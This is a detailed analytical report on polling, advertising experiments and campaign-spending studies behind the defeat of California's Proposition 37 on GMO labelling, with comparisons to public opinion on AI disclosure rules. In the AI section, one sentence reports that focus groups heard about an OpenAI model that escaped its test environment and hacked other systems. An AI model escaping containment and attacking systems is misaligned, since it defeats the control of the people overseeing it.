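It is easy to agree with a "right to know" when a pollster mentions no price or legal text. According to Proposition 37's own findings, more than 90 percent of the public wanted to know whether their food was genetically engineered. Many people voted against the measure but still held that view. In the Lake survey, 67 percent of voters still favoured labelling a month after the defeat. College graduates said they had opposed Proposition 37 by 55 to 45, yet they favoured labelling by 68 to 27.

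The Center for Food Safety's press release says that more than a fifth of No voters favoured labelling, but its own figures imply that more than a third did. Yes voters made up 48.6 percent of the electorate, so even if all of them favoured labelling, a total of 67 percent would require another 18 percent of all voters to come from the No side. The sponsor had campaigned for the measure, so its survey should be read with some caution. But the gap between the two questions is too wide for the sponsor's choice of sample alone to explain.

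Early polls also measure opinions that people have barely formed. Few voters had a reason to think about food labels in July, so a pollster's description of the measure could matter a great deal. Proposition 21, the measure in Jarvis's sample with the changed wording, had 30 percent support under the short description and 55 percent under the longer one that most voters would see.

Most early polls leave out the opponents' case. The September USC poll was a partial exception, because it told voters the official estimate of what regulating labels would cost the state and mentioned possible further costs from lawsuits. This mild statement about public money cut the measure's lead by about a third, from 37 points (62 to 25) to 24 (56 to 32). The question concerned the state budget and not the price of food, so *East County Magazine* was wrong to take the result as proof that Californians were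 not sensitive to price. Dan Schnur, the poll's director, predicted in the same article that opponents would argue about grocery bills, which they did.

The status quo vote, a No from someone who is unsure, could also turn an early lead into a defeat. In Jarvis's sample, average support for a measure hardly changed between the first poll and the vote, while opposition rose by nearly 18 points. This fits the status quo vote, since most people who were undecided at first seem to have voted No or skipped the question.

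Proposition 37 does not fit that pattern, because so many of its supporters changed sides. *Ballot Initiatives and Status Quo Bias* (2021) may explain the difference better. It presents two survey experiments and argues that opponents' arguments work better than supporters' because people give more weight to negative claims, not because uninformed voters choose No by default.

The final days of the two labelling campaigns also count against the idea that undecided voters strongly default to No. In Oregon, SurveyUSA's last poll had Yes at 44% and No at 43%, and the vote was almost exactly even, so the remaining voters split about equally. In California the evidence conflicts. If the last USC poll was right, No won about two-thirds of the undecided, but the Lake survey found that Yes won most of the voters who decided late. Supporters had begun running their own television ads by then, and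 voters who heard both sides may have been less inclined to vote No out of caution.

The Lake survey also found that Yes lost by 46 to 54 among early voters and won by 51 to 49 among Election Day voters. Lake Research concluded that the supporters' late advertising had worked. But early voters may have been more hostile to the measure from the start, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

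Robinson, Warshaw and Sides (2023), in *Ballot Measure Status Quo Bias Survey Experiments*, tested the status quo vote on other subjects, including background checks for gun buyers and the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They concluded that it probably explains some, but not all, of the gap between issue polls and ballot results, and that it did not always work in the direction they had predicted. The same researchers also compared statewide votes since 1958 with estimates of public opinion, and found that polls overstate support for initiatives that are very liberal or very conservative, as Catalist's *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling* (2021) describes.

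Early leads in polls sometimes last. The Fulcrum reports that polls on abortion matched the results of several ballot measures once analysts adjusted for each state's population. Polling was also accurate on a less prominent issue in Maine, where 86 percent of voters backed a ban on foreign spending in elections and 79 percent of Americans had supported the idea in a survey. Low public attention therefore does not defeat a measure by itself. But Mark Baldassare, who then led the Public Policy Institute of California, said in KQED's *Marijuana Legalization, Tax Measures Draw Voter Support in New Poll* that strong September support can collapse if the No side has substantial money and an argument that resonates with voters, both of which Proposition 37's opponents had.

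### What polls show about AI disclosure

Americans support the principle of AI disclosure about as widely as they supported food labels. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reported that 76 percent of adults thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text. The question did not mention a law, cost or exemption, so the result is more comparable to the claim that 90 percent of people wanted to know about their food than to a poll on Proposition 37's ballot wording.

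Gallup asked a harder question in spring 2025, in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy foundation. People had to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Support that high, when the question states a drawback, is stronger evidence than agreement with a principle. But slower development is a distant drawback for most people, and the No campaign in 2012 talked about a household's own grocery bill.

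The polls on SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, are a clearer warning. The bill went well beyond disclosure, but it did require developers to write and publish safety plans. Three polls that summer by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found between 59 and 70 percent of Californians in favour. A poll by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against. The Chamber had told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency, could bring tens of millions of dollars in fines for small startups and might drive companies out of California.

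Neither sponsor was neutral, and the Chamber's question included only one side's arguments. The question is therefore a bad measure of public opinion but a fair imitation of what voters would hear from a well-funded No campaign that met little reply. The two sets of polls differ by at least 31 points. Because they surveyed different people, that gap does not measure how many supporters would change their minds after hearing the arguments. It does show that a majority for regulating AI can disappear when pollsters describe a particular bill in its opponents' words.

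Support for AI disclosure should still be somewhat firmer than support for food labels was, because AI is prominent and unpopular. Pew found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Many people now use chatbots or see AI-generated images, so they can judge a campaign's claims partly from experience. Opponents would also find it hard to argue that telling customers they are talking to a machine would raise grocery bills.

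Dislike of the technology, however, protects a disclosure measure less than it seems to. Schnur thought in 2012 that voters supported labels because genetically modified food sounded "really scary", and 47 percent of voters in his poll backed the measure strongly. The No campaign attacked the exemptions, the lawsuits and the cost, so it didn't need to make voters like engineered corn. Opponents of an AI measure could do the same if its text had similar faults. Support is therefore probably firmest for chatbot notices and visible labels on AI content, which people can picture and which cost them little. It is probably weakest for safety reporting by frontier developers, which few voters will read and opponents can describe as a new bureaucracy.

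## Experiments: what campaign advertisements do to voting intentions

Support for Proposition 37 fell sharply in the polls while the No side's commercials were on the air. But polls can't separate the effect of the commercials from that of the editorials, the mailers and voters' own second thoughts, which all came in the same few weeks. An experiment can, because it randomly assigns who sees an advertisement, so any later difference between the groups probably comes from the advertisement.

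The most direct test used the campaigns' own commercials. For *Effects of Cost and Campaign Advertising on Support for California's Proposition 37*, McFadden and Lusk (2013) surveyed 1,003 Californians online from 20 to 27 September 2012, shortly before the television campaign began.

### One commercial, seen once

Participants first read the wording in the official voter guide and chose Yes or No. Those who chose Yes then answered a question about price. Next, all participants guessed how common engineered crops and ingredients were, watched one of two commercials picked at random, and chose Yes or No again.

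At the start, 756 people (75.4 percent) chose Yes. Everyone had to pick a side, so this share is best compared with support among decided voters, which pollsters put at 71 to 75 percent that month.

Only two television commercials were public when McFadden and Lusk designed the survey. The No commercial was about the measure's exemptions, or "loopholes", including the one for prepared food. The Yes commercial reminded viewers of the tobacco industry's deceptions and then mentioned Monsanto, to suggest that they should mistrust engineered food.

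| | Saw the No commercial | Saw the Yes commercial |
|---|---|---|
| People | 503 | 500 |
| Yes at the start | 375 (74.6%) | 381 (76.2%) |
| Moved from Yes to No | 95 | 38 |
| Moved from No to Yes | 16 | 36 |
| Yes afterwards | 296 (58.8%) | 379 (75.8%) |

The No commercial cut support by 15.7 points. The Yes commercial left it two people lower than before.

Even with 58.8 percent support, the measure would have passed comfortably. Support in the survey was 26.8 points above the 48.6 percent that the measure received in November (McFadden and Lusk print this gap as 28.3), and a single viewing of the commercial lowered support by about three-fifths of that gap. The commercial's actual contribution to the defeat may have been larger or smaller. Real voters could see it many times, along with others about lawsuits and grocery bills, which should have made the campaign's effect larger than the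 experiment's. But they could also hear the other side's reply and had days or weeks to forget what they had seen, while participants in the survey heard no reply and answered within minutes. This should have made the campaign's effect smaller. The experiment gives no way to measure either influence.

The sample was also not representative of the electorate. Participants came from an online panel that people choose to join. Their average age was 26, according to the paper's table, and about half had a degree. McFadden and Lusk repeated the analysis with only those who intended to vote, then with weights for county size, and found virtually the same results.

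A less obvious weakness is that every participant saw one commercial or the other, so no group shows what would have happened without any. Supporters had just answered a question about paying more for food, and if that question alone put some of them off, it may account for part of the 15.7-point fall. The Yes commercial may also have won back people whom the question had unsettled. McFadden and Lusk called that commercial ineffective and possibly counterproductive, but their design can't rule out that it helped. The firmest result is the 17-point gap between the two groups afterwards, which is the effect of seeing the No commercial instead of the Yes one.

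Many participants' voting intentions were also not firm. Of the 500 people who saw the Yes commercial, 74 changed their intended vote, in almost equal numbers in each direction. Participants knew little about the subject. On average they guessed that 48 percent of American corn and 45 percent of wheat came from genetically engineered seed, when the true figures were 88 percent and zero.

Age, income, education and political outlook made no detectable difference to whether the No commercial changed someone's vote, which fits the polls, where the measure lost support among both young and old. But people who thought that big brands such as Pepsi and Frito-Lay used engineered ingredients were less likely to switch to No, perhaps because they expected the label to appear on food they bought.

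### What a price did to support

The question about price reduced support more than the commercial did. McFadden and Lusk asked the 756 supporters whether they would still vote Yes if they knew the measure would raise food costs by a certain percentage, which varied at random from 5 to 25 and averaged 15. Only 388 said they would, or 38.7 percent of the whole sample, which would be a heavy defeat. The figure of 0.513 in the paper's summary table is the share of the original supporters who would still vote Yes. It is easy to misread as a narrow majority for the measure, but it leaves out the 247 people who had opposed the measure from the start.

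McFadden and Lusk used these answers to estimate Californians' willingness to pay for labels. Their model gives each person an upper limit. Someone who voted No at the start has a limit below zero, a supporter who gave up has one between zero and the percentage they heard, and a supporter who stayed has one above it. The model assumes that the limits follow a bell curve and finds the curve that best fits the answers. For an average participant, the chance of a Yes vote at a price rise of *c* percent is then about

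Φ(0.037 × (13.8 − *c*))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a point. The chance is exactly half when *c* is 13.8, so the average willingness to pay is 13.8 percent of food costs.

McFadden and Lusk thought this estimate was too high because people say they will pay more in a survey than they do in a shop, and because their sample supported the measure more than the electorate did. A common correction for the first problem, suggested by a panel of economists, is to divide by two, which gives 6.9 percent.

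A third reason seems to be that the curve fits the raw answers poorly. With no price rise, the formula gives about 70 percent support, but the survey recorded 75. At the average rise of 15 percent, it gives about 48 percent, but the survey recorded 39. Support therefore fell faster than the model predicts, and a straight line between the two recorded figures reaches 50 percent at a price rise of about 10 percent. Some people seem to have objected to any price rise at all, since even the lower rises lost more than 30 percent of supporters and cut support to about 53 percent.

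In Zilberman and colleagues' model, these are estimates of the value that voters put on labels, and the No campaign's $400 a year was a claim about their cost. That is 6.9 percent of a yearly food bill of $5,800. On the halved estimate, a household that believed the claim would still have accepted the cost if it spent more than $5,800 a year on food, but not if it spent less. McFadden and Lusk found that people with low incomes were among the most likely to drop their support over price, as were men and people who didn't think the big brands used engineered ingredients.

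The 38.7 percent does not predict the effect of an advertisement about prices, because the question told supporters to take the price rise as a fact, whereas a voter could doubt a campaign's estimate or hear the other side deny it. Supporters also seem to have treated the price rise as hypothetical and then set it aside. After the commercials, 675 people were in favour, of whom 52 had begun as opponents. Even if the other 623 included all 388 steadfast supporters, at least 235 of the 368 who had dropped their support over price had gone back to Yes a few minutes later.

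The tested commercial was about exemptions, so the experiment did not directly measure the effect of the campaign's "hidden food tax" message. An argument about the measure's text moved about one supporter in four without any mention of cost. The No side also had its separate cost argument, and a believable price could have moved more.

### When voters hear both sides

Lesenyie (2024), in *Ads and Editorials*, argues that experiments with a single advertisement exaggerate its power, because voters in a real campaign hear competing claims. Lesenyie tested this years after the election on 327 students at a public university, using a real Yes on 37 commercial that promised labels "would not cost a dime" and said the measure had no loopholes. Some students first read an editorial against the measure, adapted from one in a Californian newspaper. It warned of costs and frivolous lawsuits, and pointed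 out that dog food would need a label but restaurant food would not.

Among students who saw only the commercial, 78 percent supported Proposition 37, compared with 67 percent of those who had read the editorial first. The commercial directly answered the editorial's main complaints but did not undo their effect. Support among students who had read the editorial was also 67 percent when the commercial included a line naming Whole Foods, an organic-friendly grocery chain, as a major funder.

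The 11-point difference falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance, so it is only suggestive. The students were also mostly liberal and about 20 years old. Lesenyie ran the same test on two other California measures, with editorials and commercials that took the opposite sides. The editorials shifted support by 27 points on public electricity companies and by 14 on the vote needed to raise state fees. Opinions about food labels were apparently firmer than opinions about electricity, though still easy to move. As in the earlier experiment, every student saw a commercial, so Lesenyie's results can't show whether the Yes commercial won any support.

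Advertising does not always favour the No side. In 2008 Californians passed Proposition 2, which banned cages for laying hens, after both sides had advertised heavily. Richards, Allender and colleagues (2011), in *Media Advertising and Ballot Initiatives*, tested those commercials on 178 people in Arizona, where the campaign had not run on television. They measured bids for eggs rather than votes. Each participant received $45 and a dozen ordinary eggs, and could bid to exchange the eggs for cage-free ones. A computer drew a random price, up to the highest bid, and everyone who had bid at least that much paid it and got the cage-free eggs. Because the price was random, people had no reason to bid less than the exchange was worth to them.

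Before bidding, some groups watched a clip from *The Simpsons* that contained the Yes commercials, the No commercials or both, while others bid without seeing any. The table shows how much each set of commercials changed the average bid for a dozen eggs.

| | Yes commercials | No commercials | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bids | +$0.14 | −$0.28 | −$0.07 |
| First bids only | +$0.35 | −$0.16 | −$0.11 |
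| Statistical model | +$0.25 | −$0.07 | +$0.21 |

Richards and colleagues concluded from their model that the Yes commercials were stronger. The model adjusts for differences between participants, such as income, sex, pet ownership and concern for animals, which could easily distort the raw averages with only ten sessions of bidding. But when all the bids are counted, the raw averages suggest that the No commercials were stronger, and people who saw both sets of commercials bid less than people who saw none. The conclusion deserves only modest confidence because it depends on the method of calculation. Bids for eggs are also an imperfect guide to votes, because a person may want to ban cages for everyone but be unwilling to pay extra for cage-free eggs when others don't.

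Richards and colleagues' explanation is more useful than their estimate. The Yes commercials used celebrities and emotional appeals about cruelty, which came as bad news to viewers who had assumed that farm animals were well treated. The No commercials spoke of small farmers and freedom of choice. People tend to give bad news more weight than good news, so the Yes side had an advantage. The 2021 work on status quo bias explained the success of No campaigns in the same way. On Proposition 37, the bad news was mostly about the measure's own loopholes and cost. The Yes side tried to create bad news about its opponents by linking Monsanto to the tobacco companies, but this had no measurable benefit in McFadden and Lusk's experiment.

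### Whether the effect lasts until election day

An advertisement can change an election result only if its effect lasts until people vote. The best evidence on television advertisements comes from the 2006 campaign of Texas governor Rick Perry, who let researchers randomly choose when his commercials would start and how often they would run in 18 of the state's media markets. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) tracked the effects by interviewing about 1,000 registered voters a day.

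The television commercials raised Perry's standing only briefly. *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, reports an average gain of 4.73 points in the weeks when they ran. The effect the following week was −0.17 points, essentially zero. Radio commercials had no significant effect.

If the effects of commercials against a ballot measure fade as fast, the side that can still afford airtime when people vote will probably win. Proposition 37's opponents had about five times as much money as its supporters, so they could keep advertising through October, and support kept falling. Fast decay would also help explain why supporters' late commercials seemed to coincide with a better result for the measure among people who voted on election day.

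Perry's commercial may be a poor model for the No campaign, though. It showed landscapes and everyday Texans, with a script about pride in the state. Gerber and colleagues thought it made a favourable feeling easier to recall for a few days but gave viewers nothing to remember. A voter could remember the No campaign's claim that the same food would need a label in a shop but not in a restaurant. The effects of written arguments can also last longer. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, found that opinion pieces shifted readers' views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the shift persisted for at least a month. The newspaper editorials against Proposition 37 may therefore have had a lasting effect on their readers' support for the measure, though far more people saw the commercials.

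Unlike these two studies, Rogers and Middleton's *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?* (2012) measured votes, using Oregon's 2008 election. A political committee, Defend Oregon, planned to mail most of the state's households voting guides with advice on up to twelve ballot measures. It agreed to leave out 200 randomly chosen precincts, and Rogers and Middleton compared their official results with those of 500 precincts that received the guides. The precincts in the study had 320,921 voters.

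On ten of the twelve measures, the guides moved the margin between Yes and No by 2.5 to 6 points in the direction Defend Oregon wanted. The other two measures were hardly contested, and only one of the five versions of the guide mentioned them. Turnout did not change, and neither did the number of people who left a measure blank, so the guides must have changed how people voted. Two measures that Defend Oregon opposed lost by about two points and one point, and the guides had cut their margins by five or six points. Rogers and Middleton concluded that both would have passed without the mailing. This assumes that the guides worked as well in Oregon's larger precincts, which the experiment excluded, but even a much weaker effect there would have been enough to defeat them.

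Proposition 37 lost by 2.8 points. In Oregon, guides that recommended a Yes vote moved the margin on two measures by 3.3 and 4.2 points, after an adjustment for how each precinct usually voted. An equally effective mailing in California could have passed the labelling measure if opponents hadn't matched it. Rogers and Middleton found no sign that persuading people to vote No was easier than persuading them to vote Yes, though they had only these two contested measures on the Yes side to judge by.

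Television might not work as well as these guides did. Oregonians vote by post, so many had the guide beside them as they filled in the ballot. Most versions also looked like neutral summaries, and the committee sent different ones to conservative, moderate and progressive households. It spent only about $1.84 for each vote it added to a measure's margin. These results give more weight to Michele Simon's complaint that No on 37 had used mailers that seemed to come from the Democratic Party or the police, since a voter who trusts the apparent source may simply follow its advice.

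### Arguments for and against AI rules

Experiments on AI regulation have so far produced much smaller shifts than the No on 37 commercial did. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, questioned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation, and the rest read nothing. Of those who read nothing, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 points, while the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7 and the balanced one by 4.0.

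This is the reverse of what happened to food labels. Bad news again outweighed good news, but here the bad news was about jobs and working conditions, so it increased support for new rules, as did hearing both sides. However, the pessimistic statement did not make people more willing to sign a petition on the subject, and the optimistic and balanced statements made them about three points less willing. About 43 percent of all participants said they would sign one of the petitions on offer, and about 3 percent did.

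Large changes in what people think of AI may do little to their views on regulating it. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans short texts about AI's effect on the environment. On a scale from −100 to 100, a negative text lowered people's view of that effect by 29 points and a positive one raised it by 21. Support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies, measured on a scale of the same length, rose by only 5 points after the negative text and fell by 4 after the positive one, and the fall could have been chance. An industry campaign that only praised AI would probably not defeat a disclosure rule.

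The opposition script in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) was of this kind. Engagious, an opinion-research firm, had small groups of conservatives and liberals turn a dial to show their reactions as they listened to messages. Participants did not believe the script's promises about health, food production and the economy. They were more receptive to arguments for safety rules, especially after hearing about an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" as an idea but grudgingly accepted specific measures, including a requirement that AI companies report worrying incidents. The groups were too small to yield percentages, and they heard no attack on any particular bill.

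The closest AI counterparts to the No on 37 campaign are surveys that present respondents with arguments against specific rules. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) reported support for federal oversight of advanced AI under eight wordings, several of which set it against a competing position. Support ranged from 59 to 78 percent depending on the wording, even though the institute, which favors regulation, wrote the competing positions itself.

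The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation ran a more even-handed exercise, reported in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In the summer of 2025 it gave 1,202 adults short briefings on several proposals, with the strongest arguments on each side. Experts from both sides had reviewed the text. Between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against testing and auditing AI programs convincing, such as the claim that caution would hurt innovation. A majority also accepted that forcing companies to disclose their training data was an overreach that violated the companies' privacy. At the end, 74 percent still supported making companies tell the government, on request, how they had trained AI systems that make important decisions about people, and 80 percent supported compulsory labels on publicly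 shared deepfakes, realistic fakes made with AI.

The programme gave everyone the same briefings, so its survey can't show how much the opposing arguments reduced support. Respondents also read both cases at similar length, while Californians in 2012 heard far more from one side. Still, respondents backed the rules after reading the objections, a harder test than most early polls set. None of the objections the programme reports concerned higher bills for the respondent's own household, the kind of cost that had halved support for food labels within a single survey.

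## Statistical studies: who voted for Proposition 37 and what spending buys

An experiment can show that a commercial changes minds on the day people watch it, but an election result depends on millions of people who saw many messages or none. Some researchers have therefore studied real votes, either by comparing the places that supported Proposition 37 with those that opposed it or by comparing many ballot measures to see whether spending changes the outcome.

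### Which precincts voted Yes

*GM Labeling Regulation by Plebiscite* (Bovay and Alston, 2016) studies the vote on Proposition 37 in 16,728 precincts, the small areas into which California divides its voters. It matches each precinct's result with census figures, farm statistics and Barack Obama's share of the two-party presidential vote. It then uses a *regression*, an equation that estimates how the Yes share changes with one characteristic when the others stay the same. The equation accounts for 80 percent of the variation in the Yes share between precincts. The table shows the main results, using the figures in Bovay and Alston's *Correction* (2017).

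| Difference between two otherwise similar precincts | Difference in Yes share |
|---|---|
| 10 points more for Obama | +5.1 points |
| 10 points more adults with a degree | +0.7 |
| 10 points more white people among adult citizens | +0.7 |
| 10 points more Hispanic people among adult citizens | −0.9 |
| 10 points more women among adult citizens | −1.1 |
| Income per head of $30,000 instead of $20,000 | −1.9 |
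| 10,000 more people per square mile | +0.8 |

Party politics mattered far more than any other factor. A precinct that gave Obama 80 percent of its vote would have been about 20 points more favourable to labels than a similar one that gave him 40 percent. Support fell as income rose, up to about $91,000 per person. The No campaign had warned that the measure would hurt farmers, but precincts with many farm workers voted much like other precincts. The 2017 correction reversed the finding on corn and estimated that counties with larger harvests were slightly less favourable to labels.

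The link with Obama's vote doesn't mean that left-wing voters were more afraid of engineered food. Lusk, in *Support for GMO Labeling a Left-Wing Phenomenon?*, noted that most surveys found only small differences between left and right in beliefs about its safety, and thought the left was more willing to regulate. Khan (2012), in *San Francisco supported Proposition 37!*, also doubted that the left was especially hostile to the technology, and wrote that low socioeconomic status was the best predictor of scepticism. Party loyalty may have helped too, since the California Democratic Party had endorsed the measure. The figures are for places, so they can't show how individual Obama voters voted on it.

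Politics predicted where people stood on the measure, but in McFadden and Lusk's experiment it did not predict who would change sides.

The result for income fits a survey on engineered food by Waterfield (2015), in *Essays in Environmental Economics*, which found that people on low incomes supported regulation more strongly than their willingness to pay for products without engineered ingredients would predict. That would make their support vulnerable to an argument about prices, as McFadden and Lusk's survey also suggested.

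### Projecting the vote to other states

Bovay and Alston also used their equation to estimate that only Hawaii, Rhode Island, Vermont and the District of Columbia would have passed Proposition 37 in 2012. California rejected it despite voting heavily for Obama. They estimated that a state otherwise identical to California would have needed to give Obama almost three points more for the measure to reach 50 percent.

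The projection has held up so far, though later votes have tested only part of it. *Voting On Science* (Gelman, 2014) describes the votes on labelling measures in Washington in 2013 and in Colorado and Oregon in 2014. All three states rejected labels, as the equation implied, but Oregon's vote was so close to a tie that it hardly counts as a success for the method. The equation also predicted that Hawaii, Rhode Island and Vermont would vote Yes, but nobody has tested this because those states don't let citizens put statutes on the ballot.

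A state projected to vote No can also still adopt a labelling law. Connecticut is not on Bovay and Alston's list, yet both it and Vermont had adopted one by 2015, according to the Agricultural Policy Analysis Center's *GMO labeling* (2015). Both laws were passed by the state legislature without a popular vote.

### Why one election cannot measure the advertising

The precinct figures can't show how much the advertising changed the vote, because the campaign reached the whole state. Suppose that without any advertising one precinct would have voted 70 percent Yes and another 50 percent, and that the No campaign lowered each by 13 points, to 57 and 37 percent. The gap would still be 20 points, so the equation would give the same estimate for the effect of politics with or without the campaign. Only the equation's constant, a base figure common to every precinct, would change, and data from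 one election can't show what it would have been without the campaign.

Bovay and Alston's projection has the same problem. They fitted their equation to votes that Californians cast after the advertising, so it predicts how other states would have voted after a similar campaign. A projection from voters' opinions in September 2012, when the measure was still far ahead in California, would have produced a much longer list of states.

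Waterfield describes another weakness of studying a single election. People choose where to live partly for reasons that also affect how they vote, such as local schools or air quality, and census variables don't capture all of these. Waterfield therefore followed the same Californian neighbourhoods across several propositions from 2006 to 2012, which removes any influence that stays constant in a neighbourhood. On environmental measures that changed regulations without raising taxes or borrowing, support rose modestly with income, the reverse of the pattern for Proposition 37. The difference may come from the method, but food labels may also have appealed to different people.

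### The older finding about money

Measuring the effect of money requires comparing many ballot measures with different amounts of spending on each side. For decades, researchers who did this reached roughly the same conclusion, that heavy spending against a measure tended to defeat it, while heavy spending for one achieved little. According to Stratmann's *The Effectiveness of Money in Ballot Measure Campaigns* (2005), the political scientist Elisabeth Gerber found so little effect that she rejected the charge that economic interests buy laws through ballot measures.

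De Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser (2010), in *Financing Direct Democracy*, reproduced the finding before criticising it. They studied 329 Californian propositions from 1976 to 2004, measuring all spending in 1982–84 dollars. In a standard regression, another $1 million spent against a proposition lowered its chance of passing by 4.1 percentage points. Another $1 million spent in favour raised that chance by 0.3 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

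If that were right, Michele Simon had good reason to doubt that more money would have saved Proposition 37.

But it is unclear why supporters keep spending millions of dollars on something that apparently doesn't work. Some may have aims other than passing the measure. When Gerber surveyed 156 interest groups, many said they backed ballot measures to send a signal to legislators, to draw attention to a cause or to satisfy their members. Alternatively, the statistics may have been misleading.

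### How endogenous spending misleads

De Figueiredo (2005), in *How Much Does Money Matter in a Direct Democracy?*, attributes much of the older finding to endogenous spending, meaning that how much campaigns spend depends on a measure's chances. Supporters have little reason to spend on a measure that is sure to pass, and spend more on one that is in trouble.

For example, suppose every $1 million that supporters spend adds one point to the Yes vote. Measure A starts at 60 percent, so its supporters spend only $1 million, and it wins with 61 percent. Measure B starts at 45 percent, so its supporters spend $10 million, and it wins with 55 percent. A researcher who sees only the spending and the results will find that B's supporters spent $9 million more and got six points less. The money will seem to have hurt B, although B would have lost without it.

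The same problem can arise when opponents spend heavily against a popular measure, as they did with Proposition 37. The measure may still do better than an unpopular one that nobody campaigned against, which would make the opponents' advertising look less effective than it was.

De Figueiredo and colleagues studied campaign spending on 34 Californian initiatives from 1998 to 2004 for which the Field Poll had measured early support. Supporters spent about $250,000 more for each percentage point closer to 50 percent that a measure polled. Opponents' spending showed no such pattern, but they spent about $15.4 million more when a measure's costs would fall on one to three industries than when the costs would be negligible or widely spread.

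Proposition 37 threatened seed companies and makers of packaged food, so heavy opposition spending was predictable from its text. The same would be true of a disclosure rule for frontier AI developers, even one that polled well early on, because its costs would fall on a few companies in one industry.

### Separating money from popularity

To estimate the effect of spending, de Figueiredo and colleagues first dropped the 192 propositions that the legislature had put on the ballot. These needed a two-thirds vote in both houses, so most were uncontroversial. Supporters spent about $480,000 on each, on average, and 70 percent passed. The 137 measures that reached the ballot by petition averaged $3.6 million in support and $2.4 million in opposition, and 43 percent passed. Combining the two groups makes supporters' spending look useless, because the low-spending measures usually pass.

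They also used the square root of spending to allow for diminishing returns, so a campaign's second million dollars counts for much more than its sixty-seventh.

The main innovation was an *instrumental variable*, a characteristic that affects the vote only through campaign spending. De Figueiredo and colleagues used the stakes for industry. A measure that would bring one industry billions of dollars attracts a lot of campaign spending, but industries can't vote.

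The three researchers each read the official summary of every initiative and scored it independently, then used the median score. They rated the economic gains and losses on a four-step scale, from nothing to hundreds of millions of dollars or more over five years. They also recorded whether those gains and losses fell on one to three industries, on many or on none. An expansion of tribal casinos, for example, scored high on both size and concentration.

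The first stage of the calculation predicted each side's spending from the industry scores and other features of the measure and the election. The second estimated how the chance of passing changed with predicted rather than actual spending. The prediction doesn't use polls, so it should leave out money that donors gave because a measure was struggling.

This reversed the older conclusion about supporters' spending. At average levels of spending, another $100,000 in support raised a measure's chance of passing by 1.45 percentage points, and another $100,000 in opposition lowered it by 1.93 points. The difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. De Figueiredo and colleagues give the example of Proposition 71 in 2004, which funded stem cell research. An early poll found 45 percent in favor and 42 percent against. Supporters spent $35 million, opponents spent less than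 $625,000, and the measure passed with 59.1 percent of the vote.

The method assumes that industry's stakes influence voters only through campaign money, and Proposition 37 shows how this can fail. The cost to food companies was itself an argument against the measure, because opponents said shoppers would pay it. A newspaper editor or a shopper could have worried about higher prices without seeing an advertisement.

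The industry scores were also poor predictors of spending. Only one of the twelve figures linking them to the two sides' budgets is clearly different from zero, and it shows that opponents spend less when no industry would bear a cost. Weak predictors can bias the estimates towards the misleading ones that the method was meant to replace, and can make them look more precise than they are.

The results also depend on which measures are studied. When de Figueiredo and colleagues analysed the share of the vote for all 137 initiatives, only opposition spending had a clear effect. Among the 102 that received between 35 and 65 percent of the vote, spending on each side mattered about equally. But neither side's spending had a detectable effect in presidential election years, and Proposition 37 was on the same ballot as the 2012 presidential election. They guessed that the national campaigns had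 drawn attention away from the initiative campaigns.

Polls give some support to the conclusion that spending by both sides matters. In 11 of the 34 initiatives with early polls, opponents spent more than twice as much as supporters, and average support fell from 51 percent to 40 percent. In the 16 where supporters had a similar advantage, it fell only from 55 percent to 50 percent. The comparison is crude because donors may have been better than early polls at predicting which initiatives would win.

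### Counting commercials

Stratmann counted the television commercials each side ran for 18 Californian ballot measures from 2000 to 2004 in five media markets, the areas that receive the same local stations. He then compared counties, using *fixed effects* to allow for each measure's overall popularity and each county's general tendency to vote Yes. An extra 100 commercials in favour raised a measure's Yes vote in a county by 1.2 points, and an extra 100 against lowered it by 0.6.

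Stratmann (2006), in *Is spending more potent for or against a proposition?*, concluded that supporters' advertising was at least as productive as opponents', which contradicts the older finding even more sharply than the results of de Figueiredo and colleagues do.

De Figueiredo welcomed the work but doubted that the method fully solved the problem. A Republican county may like tax cuts and dislike tax rises, so it has no single tendency to vote Yes. If campaigns advertise most where a particular measure already appeals to voters, Stratmann's comparison will overstate the commercials' effect. To address this, Stratmann analysed liberal and conservative measures separately and got similar results, but many measures, such as those on gambling, fit neither label. Television also accounted for only 38 percent of the campaigns' spending.

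*Ballot measures, political advertising and contribution caps* (Aspuru and Navarro, 2023), a preliminary draft, uses a cleverer comparison to study the 50 measures with the most television advertising between 2010 and 2020, including Proposition 37. Some Californian counties, such as Mono and Lassen, get their television from Reno, where most viewers live in Nevada and can't vote on Californian measures. Campaigns have little reason to buy airtime there, so people in those counties see fewer commercials than their neighbours for reasons that have little to do with their politics.

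Aspuru and Navarro found far smaller effects. When one side ran 1,000 more commercials than the other in a market, the margin between Yes and No moved in its favour by about 0.8 points across all counties, and by about 1.1 points when they compared only the border counties and their neighbours. Per commercial, their estimated effect for supporters is about a thirtieth of Stratmann's. Diminishing returns may explain part of the gap, since many of the later campaigns were very large. The largest, for Proposition 22 in 2020, involved nearly 84,000 commercials.

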